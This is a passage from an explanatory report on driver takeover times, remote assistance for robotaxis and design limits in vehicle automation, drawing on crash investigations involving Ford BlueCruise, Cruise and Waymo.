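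Some experimenters based their recommendations on the shortest safe time budget, while others asked what drivers found comfortable. In one experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. With a long time budget, though, drivers who see no problem ahead may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

### The slow drivers behind the average

Takeover times are skewed to the right. Reflexes limit how fast anyone can respond, and most drivers fall within a fairly narrow range, but some take much longer. The mean therefore provides little information about the drivers most likely to crash.

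An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form an ordinary bell curve. The median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5. The share of drivers who need longer than t seconds is then

1 − Φ(ln(t / 2.5) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The mean works out at 2.8 seconds, close to the average that Zhang and colleagues found. The last column of the table shows what happens if a distraction raises the median to 3.5 seconds and the shape of the curve stays the same.

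| Time since the request | Still not in control, median 2.5 s | Still not in control, median 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 36% | 62% |
| 5 s | 8% | 24% |
| 7 s | 2% | 8% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 2% |

If a million drivers each received one such request, two per cent of them, or about 20,000, would not have responded after seven seconds. If distraction adds one second to the median takeover time, the share of drivers who need more than seven seconds quadruples. Real data probably follow a similar pattern, because Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean takeover times also had a wider spread.

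Even these figures are too favourable if the time budget ends when the car reaches the obstacle. At 120 km/h, with brakes that slow the car at 7 m/s² and no room to swerve, the head start c is 2.4 seconds, so the driver must start braking within 4.6 seconds of the request to stop in time. In the example with the 2.5-second median, 11 per cent of drivers would brake too late, rather than 2 per cent.

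The lognormal curve also assumes that every driver eventually responds. On real roads, some drivers do not respond before impact. They have no takeover time, so an average can leave them out.

### Why a simulator may flatter drivers

Participants in these experiments know that they are being watched and usually that the car may hand back control. Soares and colleagues report that most of the 36 simulator studies began with a few minutes of practice, which usually included switching between automated and manual driving. Practice makes sense when most participants have never used such a car. But Zhang and colleagues found that a previous takeover in the same experiment shortens the next one, whereas an owner may drive for months between unexpected takeovers.

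Some features of the experiments can instead make drivers seem slower to take over than they would be on the road. Most of the studies with a distracting task made it compulsory, and some rewarded participants for concentrating on it, whereas a real driver might put a phone down when approaching a busy junction. Soares and colleagues found that simple experiments in basic simulators, without a second task, had shorter takeover times and fewer crashes.

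Takeover times recorded in real cars are often shorter than those in experiments. Favarò's team collected reports of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from them, less than half the average in the experiments. Many of the people in those cars may have been professional test drivers who expected to intervene, so the figures don't show that ordinary owners would be quicker on the road. The two sets of figures also cover different situations, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the simulators alone.

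A more basic limitation is that a fast takeover may be a bad one. A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and changes lane after three. The review of 51 studies linked shorter takeover times with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate rise in crashes. Emergencies could account for much of this, since they make drivers both quicker and more likely to crash. Even so, a short takeover time doesn't prove that the takeover was safe. Crash rates would measure safety more directly, but only eight of the 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported them.

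### When the car gives no warning

A car that does not detect its own misprediction sends no takeover request. Soares and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, either of which can happen without warning the driver. A system limit is something the manufacturer knows about and may describe in the manual, such as difficulty recognising stationary vehicles. A malfunction is a failure the designers did not foresee.

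When the car does not ask the driver to take over, researchers usually measure the response from when the danger becomes visible to the driver's first input. In the review of 51 studies, takeover times were about 65 per cent shorter with an alert than without one. Drivers without an alert probably spend part of the extra time noticing the hazard and part deciding whether the car is already dealing with it.

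The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found no reliable difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard. But those supervising the automation began their first relevant manoeuvre later than those driving manually, and had less time left before a collision when they did. Most of the manual drivers responded to hazards early, while the supervising drivers apparently saw the same hazards but waited to act.

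Victor and colleagues tested this kind of waiting with real cars on a closed track. Their 106 participants all worked for Volvo Cars but had no part in developing automation. Each sat in a car that steered itself and kept its distance behind another vehicle, mostly at 70 km/h. After the car had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved about three seconds before the test car would reach an obstacle in its lane. The obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, had also been briefly visible on a bend 14 seconds before the test car reached it.

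In the first experiment, the researchers asked 30 drivers to supervise the car but told them little about its limits. The car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle. Only one driver had begun to steer by then.

The next 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. Sixteen of them read a short manual that explained their responsibility for supervising the car. The other 60 had half an hour of training that included a warning that the car did not detect objects in the road. All 76 got reminders if they looked away for too long, and half of the trained group also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

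The reminders kept drivers watching the road, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle with their eyes on it. Holding the wheel made no measurable difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained drivers who did not have to, and most of those nine had their hands on the wheel at the time.

Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact to avoid a crash. The car in the first experiment had begun braking two seconds before impact, so a driver who waited until then to see whether it would brake had only about 0.6 seconds left to brake instead, although swerving may have been possible slightly later. Trust in the automation lengthens both d and h, because a driver who expects the car to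 brake sees nothing wrong until it fails to.

This would probably happen less often on a road than it did in the study. The obstacles were soft, a second test leader acted as a backup safety driver, and a few participants said that hitting the target would not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed after reading the manual had decided not to intervene. Drivers who crashed also reported much more trust in the car than those who did not (6.2 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale), but they gave these ratings afterwards and may have reported high trust to explain what they had done. Nearly three quarters of the drivers avoided the obstacle, so the task was possible.

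### Automation complacency

Victor and colleagues' first experiment also shows how quickly people stop paying attention when automation is working well. Within half an hour, more than a third of the drivers had looked away from the road for longer than eight seconds at a stretch. A car at 70 km/h travels about 155 metres in that time. The longest look away lasted almost 40 seconds. Three of the 30 drivers reported extreme sleepiness, including the one who was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

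People develop automation complacency, which also played a part in the Tempe crash, because each check of a reliable machine finds nothing wrong and checking comes to seem pointless. Better automation can make the problem worse, which researchers call an irony of automation. Drivers stay alert when a car makes a mistake every few minutes, but they get used to doing nothing when it makes one only once a year.

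A single failure does not necessarily restore attention. For the drivers who had read the manual, the first fault came after 15 minutes, when the car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. Either their trust had recovered, or they did not connect a steering error with a failure to see an obstacle.

People who use these systems every day describe similar lapses. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a user of Tesla's driver assistance recalled forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the system off. Another recalled not paying attention when the car was new. These accounts can't show how common the behaviour is, but they describe ordinary driving without a researcher present.

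Complacency in this sense does not explain the 21 crashes on the test track, because those drivers were still watching the road. They had stopped expecting to act. A camera or steering-wheel sensor can detect a driver who looks away or lets go, but neither can measure what the driver expects the car to do. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge.

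### Two fatal crashes in hands-free cars

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes, eight days apart, that involved the same model of electric Ford. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night with BlueCruise on, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways as long as they watch the road. One person died in San Antonio, Texas, and two died in Philadelphia.

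| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Collision warning | no data; the driver recalled no alerts | the software requested one in the last 0.2 s |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s | mostly on the centre screen | towards the windscreen, probably with a phone in the way |
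| Braking or evasive steering | none | none |

The San Antonio driver had more time than most experiments allow. The second alert sounded eight seconds before impact, when the car was still about 270 metres from the stationary Honda. But the alert was a reminder to watch the road, triggered because he had been looking elsewhere, rather than a request to take over. It did not warn of an obstacle, and the car's software had not identified the Honda as a hazard. A glance ahead of only 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the monitoring timer.

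In the last five seconds before impact, the driver looked back and forth between the road and the screen, where he was probably following directions to a charging station. His three glances at the road totaled at most 0.4 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Braking at 7 m/s², he would have had to start 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time.

Recordings from the Philadelphia crash show that two seconds before impact, the car's camera and radar were tracking a moving vehicle off to the right. They then registered no vehicle for about a second. They detected a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead only 0.4 seconds before impact, and the software gave this detection its lowest confidence rating, when automatic braking required the highest. The car would have needed about 75 metres to stop, so even full braking at that moment could have made the impact only slightly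 less severe.

The software requested a collision warning even later, and the investigators could not establish whether it reached the driver. No driver could have responded to it in time, because the shortest mean takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection is 0.69 seconds, more than three times as long as the warning could have lasted.

Alcohol and speeding make the Philadelphia crash harder to compare with experiments on sober volunteers. The NTSB listed alcohol impairment in the probable cause and thought that phone use and overreliance on the automation had probably both distracted the driver. At the speed limit, the car could have stopped in about 29 metres, and the investigators concluded that its collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or soften the impact. In San Antonio, they attributed the failure to distraction by the screen and overreliance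 on the automation, and on-scene checks found no sign that the driver was intoxicated.

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report that KVIA published. This fits the NTSB's view that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. In Soares and colleagues' terms, the systems had reached their limits rather than malfunctioned. That distinction matters for deciding who is responsible, but the drivers had no more time to react because of it. Even with the system working as designed, they had to notice a stationary car themselves while travelling at more than 70 mph.

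Other motorists saw the obstacles in time. In San Antonio, a woman driving ahead of the Ford, who was controlling her own speed, moved out of the Honda's lane. Her estimates of when she did so ranged from five to 15 seconds before the crash. She said she changed lanes more quickly than usual, but not violently. In Philadelphia, the driver of the car ahead swerved around the stationary vehicles, then lost control and hit the barriers farther up the road. She was not hurt.

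## Driverless vehicles and the limits of remote help

The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia were sitting in the cars that crashed, but when a driverless taxi makes a mistake, the person meant to help may be in another state or country. In 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies about these workers: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven use remote staff, and all refused to disclose how often the staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

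In remote assistance, a person answers a question or approves a manoeuvre while the vehicle's software keeps steering and braking. In remote driving, the person controls the steering, accelerator and brakes from a distance. Waymo told Senator Markey that it has never used remote driving. Some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but they have done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

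### From the vehicle's question to the human answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents do not watch any vehicle continuously. When the software cannot determine something, such as whether a bus ahead has its warning lights on, the car sends a question, which may have to wait until an agent is free. The agent looks at the scene and replies, and the software then uses the advice or rejects it.

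A remote agent's reaction time and the latency of the link matter only after the software has flagged uncertainty. If the software makes a confident misprediction, it sends the agent no question, just as it would send a driver no takeover request. A distracted driver may still look up by chance and see the danger, but an agent who is not connected to the car cannot see the road.

### How far the car travels during the delay

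Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The other figures in the table come from the companies' answers to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The last column shows how far a car travels during the delay at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

| Operator | One-way latency | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | 2.25 m |
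| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | 3.75 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 1.5–2.1 m; 7.5 m at worst |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | 4.5 m, 1.2 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 5 m at worst |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Companies also chose what to report, so one row may give a median and another a worst case.

A remote helper's correction is delayed twice, first while the video reaches the helper and again while the command travels back to the car. If each delay is 250 milliseconds, a car moving at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres during the two delays. If the helper takes one second to react, the car covers another 15 metres before it begins to brake, and at 7 m/s² it needs 16 more to stop. The total is more than 38 metres, and a link with no delay would shorten it by only 7.5 metres.

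Research cited by Senator Markey's office suggests that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance, and no federal standard sets one. When the car is stopped, a half-second delay matters only if the scene changes in the meantime. Markey raised that possibility in his letter to the companies and noted that only Florida requires remote operators to be in the United States.

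### How long a request waits

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, or fewer if we leave out cars that are parked or charging.

Suppose that one helper serves 40 vehicles, that each vehicle sends two requests an hour, and that an answer takes 30 seconds on average. The 80 requests fill 40 minutes of every hour, so the helper is busy two thirds of the time. Some requests will arrive while the helper is dealing with another. In the simplest model of a queue with a single server, the average wait before the helper turns to a request is

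W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time an answer takes and ρ is the share of time the helper is busy. Here W is 60 seconds, and the car has its answer after 90.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Helper busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 15 s |
| 2 | 67% | 60 s |
| 2.5 | 83% | 150 s |
| 3 | 100% | grows without limit |

In the model, requests arrive at random and some answers take much longer than others. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the average wait at two requests an hour would be 30 seconds instead of 60.

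Sharing requests among helpers makes a much larger difference. If 70 helpers took requests from 2,800 vehicles in a single queue, each helper would still be busy two thirds of the time, but only about one request in a thousand would have to wait. This holds as long as the vehicles run into trouble independently. If a power cut put out a city's traffic lights and 700 cars asked for help at once, the same 70 helpers would need five minutes to answer them all, and the average car would wait more than two minutes. These request rates are hypothetical because the companies do not disclose the real ones.

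A one-minute wait for remote help annoys passengers in a stopped car, but a car moving at 15 m/s would travel 900 metres in that time. Remote staff can prevent harm when the car can delay a risky move, such as driving around an obstruction or past a stopped bus, until they answer. They cannot prevent a collision that is two seconds away, so the car has to deal with that by itself, and it also has to stop safely if the link fails.

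### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the lane of a Cruise taxi with nobody on board. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, without waiting for an answer from remote staff.

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

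| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | she lands in the taxi's lane; last chance to avoid her by braking |
| −0.25 | the software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | the taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | the taxi stops |
| 1.83 | the taxi moves off again |
| within 5 | remote staff connect while it is pulling over |
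| 5.8 | a mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | the taxi comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. It also thought that the taxi might have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation, because braking at that point would have begun about 2.1 seconds before the last moment when it could have prevented the impact. The software had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path.

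The second movement came from a separate error. The software used its tracking data from just before the impact to work out where the taxi had been hit. The lidar detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it was designed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, which it ranked as less severe. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not classify its position as a stopping place.

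The taxi stood still for a twentieth of a second and was already moving again when remote staff in Arizona connected. According to Cruise's notes from interviews about a week later, one of them had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and could "see and hear the bumps". Another had seen the car already pulling over. This evidence is second-hand, because one of the two later declined to speak to Quinn Emanuel and the other did not reply.

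Even a quick remote helper could have done little. If someone had connected at five seconds and taken one second to react, the taxi's own fault detection would already have triggered a stop. Without that fault, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet, which would take about nine seconds at its top speed of 7.7 mph. A remote stop could then have spared the pedestrian part of that distance, if the staff had a way to order one.

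According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next day, the remote assistance team judged the crash a "minor collision", for which the taxi was designed to pull over. But that judgement could not have started the movement, because the taxi moved off before anyone had connected.

Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. The staff would then have had as long as they needed to review pictures and sound that suggested a person was under the car. A stopped taxi can block traffic, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars getting in the way of emergency crews. But a rule that applies only after a possible collision with a person would rarely cause such a blockage. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

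News of what the remote staff had seen also spread slowly within Cruise. An engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the taxi had dragged someone and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had spoken to the remote staff before the interviews a week later.

Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis has large redactions. However, the account of the second movement is easier to believe than the finding that the first impact was probably unavoidable, because the account is damaging to the company that paid for it.

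### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after slowing or stopping for such buses. Waymo explained this behavior in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on to clear the way. Waymo does not mention remote agents in this explanation, and nothing would prompt the software to contact one when it had high confidence in its decision.

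Waymo knew of 12 citations for passing stopped school buses between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It said the cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed. But NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's school district described a car passing a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

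Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November, but by 1 December it had received its 20th citation, the school district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to suspend service while students were getting on and off buses, but said the company refused.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

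The car was stationary and had plenty of time. Its software correctly kept it stopped until a person gave it the wrong answer, and the software's ability to reject bad advice did not help. When Markey's office questioned the seven companies in the weeks after this incident, all of them, including Waymo, still assured it that their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions.

The NTSB has not established why the agent said no. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because four other vehicles passed the bus between the Waymo car's stop and the agent's reply, so the signals had probably been on for much longer than any normal lag. The office also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence. Half of Waymo's remote workforce is abroad and needs only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan.

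More cases followed, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported one on 25 March 2026. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the known incidents took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

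Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate had dropped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix and NHTSA opened its inquiry almost a year after it. Waymo's clean record since March also needs some care, since that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the problem. If the agent's answer set the car moving in the January case, a correction to the prediction software would not have prevented it.

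In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the agency to publish its final report 12 to 24 months after opening the investigation, which would be 2027 at the earliest.

### The child in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked by itself but struck her near its front right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

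A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb, and nobody could have done more from there. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 17 mph stops in about 4 metres. If an agent had been watching and had reacted in one second, the car would have travelled almost 10 metres before the brakes came on, even with Waymo's faster US link.

The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported Waymo's statement that the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, and the NTSB's description of her route agrees. The agency has not yet published how far away she was when she came into view or how fast the car was going when it hit her. Without those figures, it is impossible to judge whether the software braked as early as it could. It is also unclear whether 17 mph was slow enough beside a line of cars dropping off children. The limit at that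 spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres back. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March 2026, and NHTSA is investigating separately.

### Cars without a steering wheel

The Cruise and Waymo cars had a driver's seat, but nobody was in it. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. They have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

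Removing the manual controls changes very little when a collision is a second or two away, since a passenger in the back of an ordinary robotaxi cannot reach the brake pedal in time either. The controls matter more once a car has stopped in the wrong place. A company employee, police officer or firefighter can get into a conventional car and, if the operator allows it, drive it out of the way. Cruise had field staff at the San Francisco crash within 10 to 15 minutes. With a Cybercab, the people on the scene would have to rely on the car's software, a remote operator, some kind of plug-in control or a tow truck.

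Tesla's remote driving could fill part of this gap if it works on the Cybercab. At the 10 mph limit for remote driving, a car with a quarter of a second of latency each way would travel 2.2 metres before a command took effect, even if the operator reacted instantly. Tesla has not published its actual latency, and remote driving fails if the connection is lost. Removing the controls also means that a safety driver could not take over in the usual way during testing.

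Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA is examining how far that certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable to a car without manual controls. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and opening it does not mean that NHTSA has found a violation.

### Individual cases and crash rates

We cannot tell from a few investigated incidents whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one event, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one injury per 200 million miles to one per 0.9 million miles.

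Waymo has much more data. Its cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were driving more than four million a week by February 2026. In December 2025 the company claimed that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. It told CBS News that the reduction for all injury crashes was fivefold, or about 80 per cent. NPR noted that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

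These rates cover the whole service, including the software, the remote staff and the company's choice of where to drive, so they do not show how many crashes remote assistance prevents or causes. They also exclude violations that end without a crash, including all the school-bus cases reported so far. To compare those cases with human driving, researchers would need to know how often each kind of driver meets a stopped school bus and how often each passes it illegally. Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the company did not include them in its filing. In the January incident in Austin, six vehicles passed the bus, and humans were driving at least some of the other five.

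## Design choices that give a vehicle more time

Designers can give people more time to react and make safety depend less on their reaction, but they can do little to make people react faster. A car has more time before it hits an obstacle if it drives more slowly or its sensors reach farther. An early warning can help a driver respond sooner, and a car that brakes by itself does not have to wait for the driver. These other measures achieve less at high speed. A warning four seconds before impact leaves a driver 3.4 seconds to start braking in time at 30 km/h, but only 1.6 seconds at 120 km/h.

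### Speed and sensing range

A car can stop in time if the distance it covers before the brakes act, plus its braking distance, fits within the clear road ahead. Call the clear distance D, the speed v and the braking deceleration a. Let r be the whole delay before braking, which is d + h + l in the condition given at the start. Then

vr + v²/2a ≤ D

and the highest speed that satisfies this is

v = √(a²r² + 2aD) − ar

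A car that has 60 metres of clear view and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 82 km/h if the response takes one second, but only from about 44 km/h if it takes four. The table also covers a wet road and a longer view.

| Delay before braking | 60 m, dry (7 m/s²) | 60 m, wet (4 m/s²) | 120 m, dry (7 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 92 km/h | 72 km/h | 135 km/h |
| 1 s | 82 km/h | 66 km/h | 124 km/h |
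| 2 s | 65 km/h | 55 km/h | 106 km/h |
| 4 s | 44 km/h | 40 km/h | 78 km/h |

A half-second delay before braking is plausible for a car that brakes by itself. A four-second delay is about right for a car that takes 1.3 seconds to detect a problem and then hands over to an average driver. The second car travels 49 of the 60 metres available for stopping before the brakes come on, which is why a wet road lowers its safe speed by only 4 km/h.

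D is the distance at which the software correctly assesses the obstacle, which may be much shorter than the distance at which a sensor first detects it. In Tempe, radar detected Elaine Herzberg from more than 100 metres away, but the software identified the emergency only at about 22 metres. At that distance, a car that starts braking at 7 m/s² after half a second can stop in time only if it is travelling at 52 km/h or less, and Uber's car was travelling at almost 70 km/h. Parked vehicles also shorten D. Where a child could step out 10 metres ahead, a car with the same delay and braking would have to stay below 32 km/h to stop in time.

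*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this reasoning to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a Level 3 car on motorway-like roads without continuous supervision. Manufacturers must base the top speed they declare on how far ahead the sensors can reliably recognise a target, allowing for wear over the car's lifetime. In bad weather, the system must slow to a speed its sensors can support, and it must always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. An amendment set out in *UN R157* (2022), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), raised the cap to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second must correctly judge about 111 metres of road ahead. If it waits four seconds for a driver before braking at the same rate, it must correctly judge about 237 metres.

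For vehicles that cut in from the next lane, the regulation contains a version of the condition d + h + l + c ≤ T. The system must avoid a slower vehicle if its movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is longer than

v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35

seconds, where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. The fraction is the head start c for braking at 6 m/s², and 0.35 seconds is the delay the regulation allows before braking. For a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds. An average driver who had to take over first would need about 3.6 seconds, so the regulation requires the car to avoid collisions that such a driver could not.

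The same is true of the gap to the vehicle in front. At 60 km/h, the system must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind it. If the vehicle in front brakes fully and both have equally good brakes, the car behind must start braking within 1.6 seconds to avoid a collision, but the average takeover takes 2.7 seconds.

Unlike a warning or braking system, a speed limit works even when the software has detected nothing. A firing limit on a weapon restricts damage in much the same way. However, lower speeds make journeys longer, and a car that travels much more slowly than the traffic around it creates a hazard.

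### How many warnings are real

A system that warns the driver earlier has to act on weaker evidence. Emergencies are also so rare that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a system checks the road a million times and ten of those checks occur during emergencies. It detects 99 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 0.01 per cent of the other checks. On average it produces 9.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. At one check a second, a million checks take about 278 hours of driving. The driver would get a false alarm about every three hours and a real one about every 28 hours.

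| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

Better detection barely helps, because a system that caught all ten emergencies would raise the share of real alarms only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. The false-alarm rate has to fall, and the usual ways of lowering it are to demand stronger evidence or wait for several checks to agree, both of which use up time. The calculation counts every check separately, but on a real road one confusing shadow might cause false detections in 20 checks in a row, and the driver would hear a single alarm.

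A driver who has heard ten false alarms for every real one has good reason to look before braking, and looking adds to h. False alarms are more serious when the car brakes itself, because needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Uber introduced action suppression for this reason, and the Ford in Philadelphia would not brake automatically without its software's highest confidence rating. It makes sense to let a car vibrate the seat on weaker evidence than it needs for full braking.

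### Software that predicts its own failure

A collision warning usually depends on the car correctly identifying what is on the road, so it can fail when the car gets this wrong. Some researchers have therefore built monitors that estimate whether the driving software itself is about to fail.

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes an early system for warning drivers before the software fails. The researchers defined failure by how far the software's steering and speed differed from a human driver's in the same scene. They trained a neural network to alert the driver if it expected a failure within the next two seconds. This gives the driver at most two seconds, which is less than the average takeover time, even without counting the time the car needs to brake.

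Later work predicted failures further ahead. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) reports predicting them seven seconds in advance, with accuracy above 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. One model used camera images to recognise difficult scenes, such as crowded intersections, several seconds before any trouble. Another used data on the car's movement to detect sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. The system averaged the two models' failure probabilities. The data came from 14 hours of automated driving by BMW, according to one researcher's summary of the paper.

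Experiments commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, so the lead time is useful. But if the system checked once a second and sounded an alarm at every positive result, a driver in safe traffic would get a false alarm every five seconds on average. The system is better suited to making the car slow down a little or leave a larger gap, which has almost no downside when the prediction is wrong.

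*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a monitor that reads the messages between parts of the driving software. The messages contain detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned route, and steering and braking commands. A small neural network uses about a quarter of a second of messages to calculate the risk of a collision within three seconds. The calculation takes about 2.5 milliseconds, so the monitor itself adds hardly any latency.

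The tests used Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. In one scenario, other cars cut in or braked suddenly on a highway. In the other, the car crossed an intersection with no protected signal phase while five vehicles turned or drove across its path. Cheng and colleagues set the alarm threshold at two levels, aiming for false positives in 5 per cent or 1 per cent of safe moments. The table's numbers of safe runs with a false warning are calculated from the precision figures they report.

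| | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs that ended in a crash | 25 of 75 | 99 of 132 |
| **5% threshold:** crashes with a warning | 25 of 25 | 98 of 99 |
| Median time from warning to crash | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |
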